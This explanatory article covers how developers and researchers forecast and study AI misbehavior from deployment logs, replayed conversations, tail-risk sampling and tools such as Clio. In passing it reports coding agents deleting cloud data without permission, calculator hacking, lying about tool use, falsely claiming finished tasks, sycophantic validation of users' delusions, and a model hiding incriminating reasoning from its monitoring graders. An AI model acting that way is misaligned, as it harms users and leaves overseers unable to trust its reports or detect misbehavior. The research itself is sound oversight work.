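Conversations that involve tools are harder to replay. A coding agent, a model that works on software by running commands and editing files, may make hundreds of tool calls in one task. The result of each call depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would be dangerous, because it could do the damage the test is supposed to predict.

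Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the results of the tool calls. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, and supplied the simulator with:

- the original conversation, so that identical calls could get identical results
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which the simulator could run commands
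- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To test realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6 percent of the time without these aids and 49.5 percent with all of them. Random guessing would produce an error rate of 50 percent.

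A simulation that fools a model can still give inaccurate rates of misbehavior. For example, a simulator could produce convincing file listings but leave out the rare error message that leads an agent to cheat. A more direct check is to replay GPT-5.4's tasks through GPT-5.4, and OpenAI reports that the resulting rates of misaligned behavior matched the real ones "just about, within error bars." But the original conversation is less useful to the simulator when a new model approaches the task very differently, which is when a forecast would be most valuable.

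### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has started to publish these forecasts when it releases a model. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) predicts that graders would flag for harassment about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. The observed rate for GPT-5.4 was 63.4, but OpenAI changed its simulation considerably in between, so the numbers do not show a sevenfold improvement.

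The card relies mainly on predicted changes, comparing simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on the same prefixes so any constant bias in the environment cancels out. Earlier results suggest this helps with some behaviors and not others. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that 3 percent fall to GPT-5.2's production rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the observed 63.4 than the raw forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, the same adjustment would have lowered the forecast from 92 to 81, further from the observed 110.

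Stress tests and simulations still give conflicting results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Compared with GPT-5.5, the simulation predicted a 40 percent rise in sexual content violations, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, but failures on the stress test's difficult sexual prompts fell slightly, from 5.6 to 5.2 percent. For gore, OpenAI's new name for the violence category, stress-test failures rose from 20 to 29.2 percent, but the simulation predicted no significant change. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold, under which about one comparison in ten would look significant by chance, so the predicted rise in sexual content violations may not be real.

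The card also reports how faithful the simulation was when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's traffic through GPT-5.5 itself. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. A developer can run this check before release because it needs only the old model. But OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much. A forecast is useful as a public commitment only if the company keeps the measurement stable until it can compare the forecast with the outcome.

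The simulation predicted that, in internal coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. The simulated continuations passed as real 42 percent of the time, less often than in the earlier study, but the judge was now GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have been better at detecting simulations.

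OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. This figure only compares the two models on tasks from OpenAI's own staff, so it does not give a rate for the public. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI's graders have relied on that reasoning to detect misalignment, so some of the drop in flags might be due to misbehavior becoming harder to detect.

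### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers, who cannot replay ChatGPT's private traffic, can replay the public WildChat collection instead. Williams and colleagues had each of three models write a new final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were correct about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

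WildChat predicts deployed behavior surprisingly well for a collection of conversations two or three years old, many of them from enthusiasts testing the model. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed it through five OpenAI models. They describe the material as thin, with at most two user messages in about two-thirds of the conversations and only a single greeting in 3 percent. Yet GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to that in deployment, so old conversations can reveal a failure that did not exist when people wrote them.

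WildChat is much less useful for forecasting behavior that involves tools. For six tool-related behaviors, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the others. A few counts near zero could inflate that ratio, but forecasts for these behaviors were also significantly worse on a second measure that allows for sampling noise. Across all behaviors, 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. An outsider could use such a forecast to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to detect a 50 percent increase.

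Outsiders also have less access than the researchers who validated the method, and they usually cannot read a model's chain of thought. In Williams and colleagues' data, hiding the chain of thought from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behavior from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. In the companion study, hiding it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll also generated the replies with the same safety systems OpenAI uses in production, which outsiders using the API might not be able to reproduce.

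A public collection of conversations is useful mainly because anyone can use it to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag anything it considered misaligned. For 11 of the models, they compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in synthetic conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. One possible explanation is that models that behave well in ordinary chat also behave well under pressure. Another is that Petri's overall scores depend largely on common faults, such as overconfidence, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about rarer and more serious ones. GPT-5.4 may also rate other OpenAI models too leniently, and Sheahan and Carroll can't rule that out by repeating the test with another OpenAI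 judge, as they did.

### Failures that appear in use but not in tests

Stress tests usually show more failures than production does, but they can also show fewer. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 failed none of the Challenging Prompts on extremism, yet graders flagged 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 of every 100,000 production replies, respectively. A model may pass every prompt in a test because it is safe in those situations, because the test omits the situations in which it fails, or because the test is too small.

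Size alone can explain a lot. If a model fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that a clean result can plausibly hide:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A model with no failures in a thousand trials could still have a failure rate of 0.3 percent, or 300 per 100,000. The extremism scores in the GPT-5.6 card are all multiples of 1/53 (rounded to three decimals), which suggests that the test has only 53 prompts. If earlier versions of the test were as small, a model with a perfect score could still fail on nearly 6 percent of such prompts.

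The limit applies only to the kind of prompt in the test, so a million clean replies to questions about cooking would provide no evidence about extremism. In production, flags at a rate as low as 4.6 per 100,000 could be mostly false alarms, so someone needs to read the flagged replies before concluding that the test missed anything.

Williams and colleagues also estimated how common a new kind of misbehavior had to be for their audit of GPT-5.4's production traffic to detect it reliably. They assumed the audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times in a sample of about 700,000 conversations. They wanted a 95 percent chance of catching every kind above the threshold and allowed for up to ten kinds, so the chance of missing each one could be at most 0.5 percent. A behavior that appears 20 times on average in such a sample has about a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than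 ten times. They therefore set the threshold at 20 in 700,000, or about 0.003 percent of conversations.

The audit found no new misbehavior, which is consistent with the prediction that none exceeded the threshold. But the calculation assumes that ten examples are enough for the audit to detect a pattern, and the only evidence for this is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking. The threshold is also high for a product this large, since a behavior just below it would occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies.

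OpenAI does not expect the simulation in these experiments to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and it recommends adversarial testing for rarer and more serious failures.

### Estimating rarer failures

Developers can measure rarer failures by replaying more of the prefixes that look risky and giving each less weight in the estimate, as Pinterest does with risky posts. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million replies, and 90 percent of cases come from 1 percent of prefixes that a classifier can recognize. A random sample of a million prefixes would contain about one failure. Half a million prefixes from the risky group would instead produce about 45, enough for a decent estimate. But if the other half million came from the remaining prefixes and produced no failures, the failure rate there could still be six in a million, several times the true overall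 rate. The method gives precise estimates only for risks the classifier can find.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment. A prompt that usually draws a safe reply may still draw a harmful one on the thousandth attempt, so the researchers estimate each test prompt's probability of drawing a harmful reply and look at the highest values. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability exceeded by only one prompt in *n*. They found that −log *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink as a power of *n*, which gives a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. They fit this line to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it to larger *n*.

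Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one in 9 million probability of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 3,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −16 and −8, so the logarithm halves with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If that pattern continues, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 would have a logarithm of −4, or a probability of 1.8 percent, and the riskiest in 100,000 would have a probability of 13.5 percent. The developer might never see a failure in a test of 1,000 prompts, but could still predict that some user would find a prompt that causes failures fairly often.

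Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the probability of misuse for the riskiest of 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. This is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but not to compare two similar models. The method assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts. The researchers did not study what happens when users change their behavior, or extrapolate by more than a factor of about 1,000. Because only ten prompts determine the extrapolated line, a different random sample can change the forecast considerably.

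Estimating the probability for each prompt is expensive if harmful replies are very rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect replies from it, and weight each harmful reply by how much less likely the original model was to write it:

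estimated risk = average of (probability under the original ÷ probability under the unsafe version), counting harmless replies as zero

If the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, a sample of 500 replies would probably contain none. If the unsafe version does so once in ten attempts, it would produce about 50 harmful replies in a sample of the same size, each with a weight of around 0.001. The estimate for the original model is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, which is the correct rate of one in 10,000. In experiments, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

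Their results also show that a single reply per prompt reveals little. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered 313 harmful requests once each, always choosing the most likely next word, both gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent. Over 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, Llama answered 74 percent of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 63.9 percent. Slight rewording had an even larger effect. For one request to demean someone because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand when another model paraphrased the request. A test with one wording of each request could therefore miss a failure that users would soon run into, because they phrase things differently.

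The method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on small models that answered single messages without a chain of thought. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a method that requires only the model's replies. They generate prompts from a mathematical distribution and move step by step toward those that produce more extreme behavior, such as very long answers, while tracking how rare each step is. But real users' prompts don't come from that distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating their probabilities as estimates of how common the behavior is in deployment.

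A developer has the model's weights and the real prefixes, so it could combine replay with importance sampling. Suppose one prefix in 10,000 creates a dangerous situation, and the model fails in that situation once in 10,000 attempts. The overall failure rate is one in 100 million, so replaying a million prefixes once each would almost certainly find no failures. But about 100 of those prefixes would be dangerous. If the developer had some way to pick them out, it could generate 500 replies to each from an unsafe version of the model, and those 50,000 replies could reveal the failure rate.

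## Finding patterns in logs and testing them by experiment

Replaying old conversations can forecast how often a new model will misbehave, but it does not explain why. Logs seldom explain it either, because the conversations that go wrong differ from the rest in many ways. An experiment can isolate a cause, but only if someone thinks to test for it. Some researchers therefore use logs to suggest hypotheses and experiments to test them. Tamkin and colleagues, who built Clio, argue that patterns from real use can inform later tests and safeguards.

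### How Clio groups conversations

Clio uses language models to read conversations and normally shows analysts only summaries of large groups of conversations. It first extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as the language, the number of turns or the topic. A model writes the topic as a short description that leaves out private details. Clio converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups the embeddings by assigning each one to the nearest group center.

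A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing to narrow ones such as help with a dark comedy. Analysts can color the resulting map by another facet, such as the share of refusals, to see where a behavior is concentrated. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups. For safety investigations, however, Anthropic drops both safeguards, can trace results to individual accounts, and lets a few authorized staff read flagged conversations.

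Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics. It reconstructed the broad categories with 94 percent accuracy, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Topics are probably easier to recognize than behaviors such as subtle flattery, so this figure may not apply to studies of model behavior.

Clio can find patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. For example, it found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation. Clio also found groups of harmless conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged, including requests for résumé advice and discussions of combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. Few testers would have thought to include either in a test for false alarms.

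Clio can also miss behaviors that occur across many topics, because it groups conversations by one facet at a time and a map of topics would scatter them. To find such a behavior, an analyst would have to ask for a facet that describes the model's conduct. Clio can misread sarcasm, cannot establish what a user intended, and is not useful for finding a single extreme case. Tamkin and colleagues say that its results are leads that need further validation, and that it cannot prove that a behavior is absent.

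### Disempowerment in Claude's logs

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study whether conversations with Claude could undermine people's judgment. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or that their value judgments or actions do not reflect their own values. The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could disempower someone.

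They analyzed 1.5 million conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three forms of potential. The frequencies below come from the summary Anthropic published with the paper.

| Form | What counts as severe | Frequency of severe cases |
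|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms delusional beliefs or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

One in 1,300 is about 1,100 conversations in the sample. If Opus wrongly flagged 0.04 percent of conversations, half of those would be false alarms. More than 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human rating, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that rated every conversation mild would fail it only on the severe ones.

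The researchers then had Clio group descriptions of the behavior instead of topics, which produced 132 groups from 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which Claude endorsed what the user already believed, such as a theory that they were under surveillance. Claude rarely made things up outright. Most users sought confirmation and built on it, and in most groups the distortion grew as the conversation continued. A tester could turn this pattern into a hypothesis about how one confirmation affects the next reply.

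The study also looked at four "amplifying factors": vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence on the AI and treating it as an authority. Disempowerment potential was generally more common when these factors were more severe. But Sharma and colleagues had chosen the factors partly because they stood out in early analyses of real conversations. If those conversations overlapped with the main sample, the correlation partly repeats the observation that led to the choice of factors. The definitions of the factors and of disempowerment potential also overlap, since a user who asks Claude to make every decision is likely to count as both dependent and at risk of action distortion.

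### Higher ratings for the flagged conversations

To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of positive ratings than average, for all three forms. This fits the hypothesis that people like replies that may disempower them.

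The ratings cannot establish that preference. Most people never press either button, and those who do may have had unusually good or bad experiences. Each rating also applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Someone who wants reassurance about a partner may be grateful for any patient answer, so a high rating may have little to do with the distortion.

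Users gave below-average ratings when they appeared to have acted on Claude's advice against their own values, or to have adopted value judgments that were not their own. This is partly because the grader identified these cases by signs such as regret, and users who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs up. But users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they did not know the beliefs were false.

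Moderate and severe disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. A shift toward personal topics does not fully explain this, because the rates rose within the high-risk topics too. But the mix of people who give ratings may have changed. For example, suppose that 20 of 1,000 rated conversations show disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints about basic errors. If a better model eliminates those errors, and with them the complaints, the same 20 conversations make up 4 percent of the ratings instead of 2.

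### Testing a preference model

If people reward disempowering replies, training on their preferences could make such replies more common. Developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would score disempowering replies higher than other replies.

The researchers could not use the logged conversations directly, for privacy reasons, so they had Opus 4.5 write 3,600 synthetic ones. Each ended with a message that invited a disempowering reply, such as a request to make a decision for the user. Haiku 4.5 answered each one ten times under a system prompt that told it to validate users and give them firm directions. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that most often drew disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each without that system prompt,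 and Opus 4.5 labeled which ones supported disempowerment.

The test uses best-of-*N* sampling, in which the preference model scores *N* replies and the researchers keep the highest-scoring one. A larger *N* gives the preference model more influence. Suppose 40 percent of the replies to a prompt support disempowerment. If the preference model's scores are unrelated to this quality, the selected reply will support disempowerment 40 percent of the time for any *N*. If the model always scores such replies below the others, the best of four will support disempowerment only when all four do, or 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6 percent of the time.

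Sharma and colleagues compared three selectors: a standard preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, one that always avoided disempowering replies, and one that always chose them. With the standard model, the share of disempowering replies did not change substantially as *N* grew. The preference model therefore neither reproduced the tendency in the users' ratings nor corrected for it.

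A flat average can hide opposite preferences on different prompts. In one published example, a tired user with a work deadline asks the AI to "just decide for me". The preference model scored a reply that issued direct orders at 0.838 and one that left the decision to the user at −0.139, although both told the user to eat first and then go back to work. The researchers chose this example to illustrate a preference for disempowering replies, so it does not show how common that preference is.

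The grader was also noisy. It sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, which would tend to hide a real preference. In other cases it labeled replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "you know best". Sharma and colleagues warn that the true effect may be smaller than the measured one.

The experiment did not directly test the pattern in the ratings. It used a preference model instead of users and synthetic conversations instead of real ones, so its result could be correct even if users do prefer disempowering replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues came closer in their randomized experiments on sycophancy, where they varied the reply and then asked people to rate it. A direct test would do the same with disempowering replies, and ask participants to rate them again a few weeks later.

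### From a log pattern to training data

In Anthropic's guidance study, researchers used a pattern in logs to change the model. They found that sycophancy was more common when users pushed back, and identified specific ways people did this, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They then created synthetic conversations about relationships in which users pushed back in these ways. Claude wrote two replies to each, and a separate copy graded how well the replies followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how the model should behave.

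Anthropic used these scenarios in training Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, the two models that improved on its stress test. It doesn't claim that the training data caused the improvement, because many other things changed between model generations and it had no otherwise identical model trained without the data. Better general reasoning or another part of the training could have had the same effect. To isolate the effect of the data, a developer could train two copies of a model from the same starting point, add the synthetic conversations to the training of only one, and run both through the same test.

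Anthropic describes the lower sycophancy on subjects other than relationships as generalization, but one would also expect a broad improvement if the synthetic relationship data had contributed little. The evidence that this data caused the improvement would be stronger if relationship guidance had improved much more than everything else.

The improvement also doesn't confirm that pushback was the main cause of the original problem. The earlier calculation showed that more frequent pushback explains little of the gap between relationships and other subjects. Training against pushback could still help even if pushback wasn't the main cause.

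### A sequence assembled from several studies

Neither study goes all the way from a pattern in logs to a confirmed cause and a measured change in use. A fuller sequence would have six steps:

1. Discover a pattern in one sample. Tamkin and colleagues do this by grouping real conversations, and Williams and colleagues by auditing replayed ones.
2. Fix the definition and the grader. Williams and colleagues freeze the grader's instructions before they make a forecast.
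3. Measure prevalence in fresh logs. This adapts a proposal by Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, to discover categories in one set of texts and estimate effects in another.
4. Vary the suspected cause alone. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, do this by editing prompts.
5. Predict how the behavior will change in use, as Williams and colleagues do for new models.
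6. Check the prediction after release with the same grader, which Williams and colleagues also do.

None of these works carries out the whole sequence. Williams and colleagues come closest, but their forecasts compare whole models and do not isolate a cause within a conversation.

Researchers could combine these steps to study how user pushback affects sycophancy. Suppose they confirm in fresh logs that users push back in 21 percent of relationship conversations. They then run the same conversations with and without the objection, and find sycophancy in 40 percent of those with it and 20 percent of those without it. The expected rate of sycophancy in deployed relationship conversations is 0.21 × 40% + 0.79 × 20%, or about 24 percent. If new training removes the effect of pushback and changes nothing else, the rate should fall to 20 percent.

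A fall to 10 percent after release would mean that something else had also changed. If the rate stayed at 24 percent, the training might not have worked outside the test, or users might have started bringing harder cases. The developer could distinguish between these two explanations by running the same set of old conversations through both models.

### Why a pattern needs fresh data

A pattern almost always looks stronger in the data that suggested it than in new data. Suppose a model flatters users in 2 percent of conversations on every topic. An analyst sorts 100,000 conversations into 200 topics of 500 each and looks for the topic with the most flattery. The average topic has 10 cases, but chance alone will typically give the highest one about 19, or nearly 4 percent. If the analyst tests that topic on the same data, as though it were the only one examined, the p-value will be below 0.01.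 Another 500 conversations on that topic would contain 10 cases on average.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or "double dipping". In its example, researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on a set of neurons, then divide the neurons by how active they were before treatment. The least active neurons now seem to become more active, and the most active less so. This can happen even if the treatment did nothing, because extreme measurements tend to be closer to the average when repeated.

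Text adds a further problem, because researchers often invent their categories while reading it. Egami and colleagues point out that a different sample might have led to different categories, so the label on one document can depend on what the other documents contain. They propose settling the categories on a training set, then estimating effects on a test set that nobody has used to develop the categories. Splitting the data this way leaves less for each step.

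*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that the general rule against using data twice is too broad. It quotes a narrower version, under which the problem arises when the choice of what to test is not independent of the test result. For example, an analyst who picks the ten largest topics and then measures flattery in them in the same logs avoids this problem if a topic's size is unrelated to random variation in its flattery rate.

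The size of the bias also depends on how many patterns the analyst searched and how much data each one had. Anthropic singled out relationships from only nine subjects and had about 4,500 conversations about them. Random error in the 25 percent sycophancy rate is about 1.3 percentage points either way, so selection is unlikely to have inflated it much. Testing on new data would matter far more for an explanation chosen from hundreds of possible features of those conversations.

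*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated method that separates finding patterns from testing them. The method compares a model before and after a change, such as an edit to a fact it has learned. For each group of related prompts, one language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and proposes a difference between the two versions. Another model then scores replies to new prompts for how well they fit the proposed difference, and it isn't told which version wrote them. A statistical correction keeps the expected share of false findings at or below 5 percent of those that pass.

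In one test of edited facts, about 41 of 135 proposed differences passed. The rest may have been chance patterns, or real differences too small to detect. Those that passed were mostly subtle. Given one reply from each version, someone using the scores to pick the right one would succeed about 63 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When Pope and colleagues deliberately gave a model one of 36 personas, the method identified it in every run.

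They also kept all replies to a prompt on the same side of the split, so that near-duplicates could not appear in both halves. For chat logs, an analyst should likewise split by user, since one person may bring up the same quarrel in 30 conversations. Drawing the second sample from a later month would also test whether the pattern lasts, but the pattern could then fail to reappear because users had changed.

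### Varying one cause at a time

Fresh data can confirm that two things occur together, but not that one causes the other. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, an automated system that looks for causes by editing prompts. They drew most of their prompts from WildChat and had a model answer each one 30 times. An investigator model looks for unexpected behavior in the replies, then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, collects new replies and measures how often the behavior still occurs. A separate judge scores how well the results support the explanation. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2.

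In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function adds its second input to a random whole number, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies, usually 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", it made the error in only one of 30 replies. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error. Gemma was apparently relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

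That result is strong evidence of a cause because the edit left the calculation unchanged and the difference is far too large to be chance. But rewriting a sentence may change its tone, length and meaning together, and Karvonen and colleagues filter out such cases when they build their test set. They rely on the measured effect of each edit and do not treat the investigator's written explanations as established fact, since many are likely to be partly wrong.

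Inspecting a model's internal activity may not replace the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues gave another model three tools for inspecting that activity and asked it to predict which edits would change a behavior. None of the tools improved on predictions made from the transcript alone.

Researchers can change a prompt more easily than they can change how a person behaves. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found correlations between what participants said to an AI assistant and how the assistant responded. To test for a causal link, the researchers rewrote single messages from participants and had the assistant answer again, keeping the earlier conversation and the state of the task unchanged. They had first tried to simulate participants from start to finish, but the resulting conversations differed from real ones.

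This design can show that rephrasing a question changes the kind of answer the model gives. Nobody received the new answer, though, so measuring whether people learn more from it requires assigning the replies to real people.

### The case for starting in the laboratory

Logs can reveal a failure only after users have encountered it. If an analyst needs 20 examples of a dangerous reply to notice a pattern, about 20 people will have received one before the investigation begins. Even one such reply may be unacceptable if it gives advice on building a weapon.

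Logs also provide no evidence about abilities that no released model has. In October 2024, Anthropic launched a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The company had tested for risks beforehand, but it could use Clio to look for problems it had not anticipated only after the launch. By then, any serious problem could already have affected users.

Researchers can also run laboratory tests that would be unethical with real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) combines human experiments with synthetic conversations, in which one language model plays a participant with a set level of expertise and resistance. In some conversations the tested model's goal is to steer the participant toward a decision, and in the control conversations it only helps the participant decide. Because no person reads the replies, the researchers could prompt the tested model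 to be more adversarial than would be acceptable in a human study. The synthetic conversations are evidence about what the model will try, but weak evidence about whether it would persuade people.

Researchers can also find a mechanism by experiment before measuring how often it occurs, as with the Gemma error. A company could search its coding logs for functions with similar input names, measure how often its model misstates the range, and decide whether the problem deserves attention. If such functions appear in one coding conversation in 10,000 and the model is wrong about 87 percent of them, the error affects about nine coding conversations in 100,000.

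Researchers who start with logs tend to miss problems that are rare or leave no visible trace in text, while those who start in the laboratory tend to miss problems they can't imagine or reproduce. When a failure would be severe, waiting for logs usually does more harm than starting in the laboratory. For everyday behavior such as excessive praise, observing logs for a few weeks does less harm and may keep researchers from studying a situation that users rarely face.

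### Researchers without access to logs

In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues made an early argument for observing AI systems in the field. Scientists cannot fully understand an animal's behavior apart from its environment, they argued, and researchers likewise have to study an algorithm together with the people and institutions around it. They wanted this observation to accompany randomized experiments.

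Some effects also take time to appear. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2019), Iyad Rahwan said that developers may focus on short timescales, but can learn about long-term behavior only after deployment. Even with access to logs, the disempowerment study can miss slow effects because it examined conversations one at a time. A user who slowly gives up making decisions over six months might never have a conversation that looks severe on its own.

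Rahwan and colleagues noted that companies keep most of the relevant code and data secret, so outside researchers can often observe only a system's inputs and outputs. With chatbots, outsiders see even less, because they can send their own messages and read the replies but cannot see what other people ask or how those conversations develop.

Public collections of conversations let outside researchers carry out part of this sequence. Karvonen and colleagues discovered behaviors in WildChat and tested their causes on models that anyone can download. But the choice of collection affects what researchers find. Tamkin and colleagues found that WildChat contains many requests for image-generation prompts, while LMSYS-Chat-1M contains more attempts to test a model's limits. A pattern found in either collection may be rare in a company's own traffic, and outsiders usually cannot check whether it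 is.

Sheahan and Carroll suggest that companies help build newer public collections from people who consent to share their conversations, and compare the results with private logs. Companies can also publish their graders. Sharma and colleagues released their instructions for classifying disempowerment so that others could compare AI products. An outside group could also give a company a definition, a grader and a prediction, all fixed in advance. The company would then run the grader on fresh logs and publish the rate and its error estimates without releasing any conversations.
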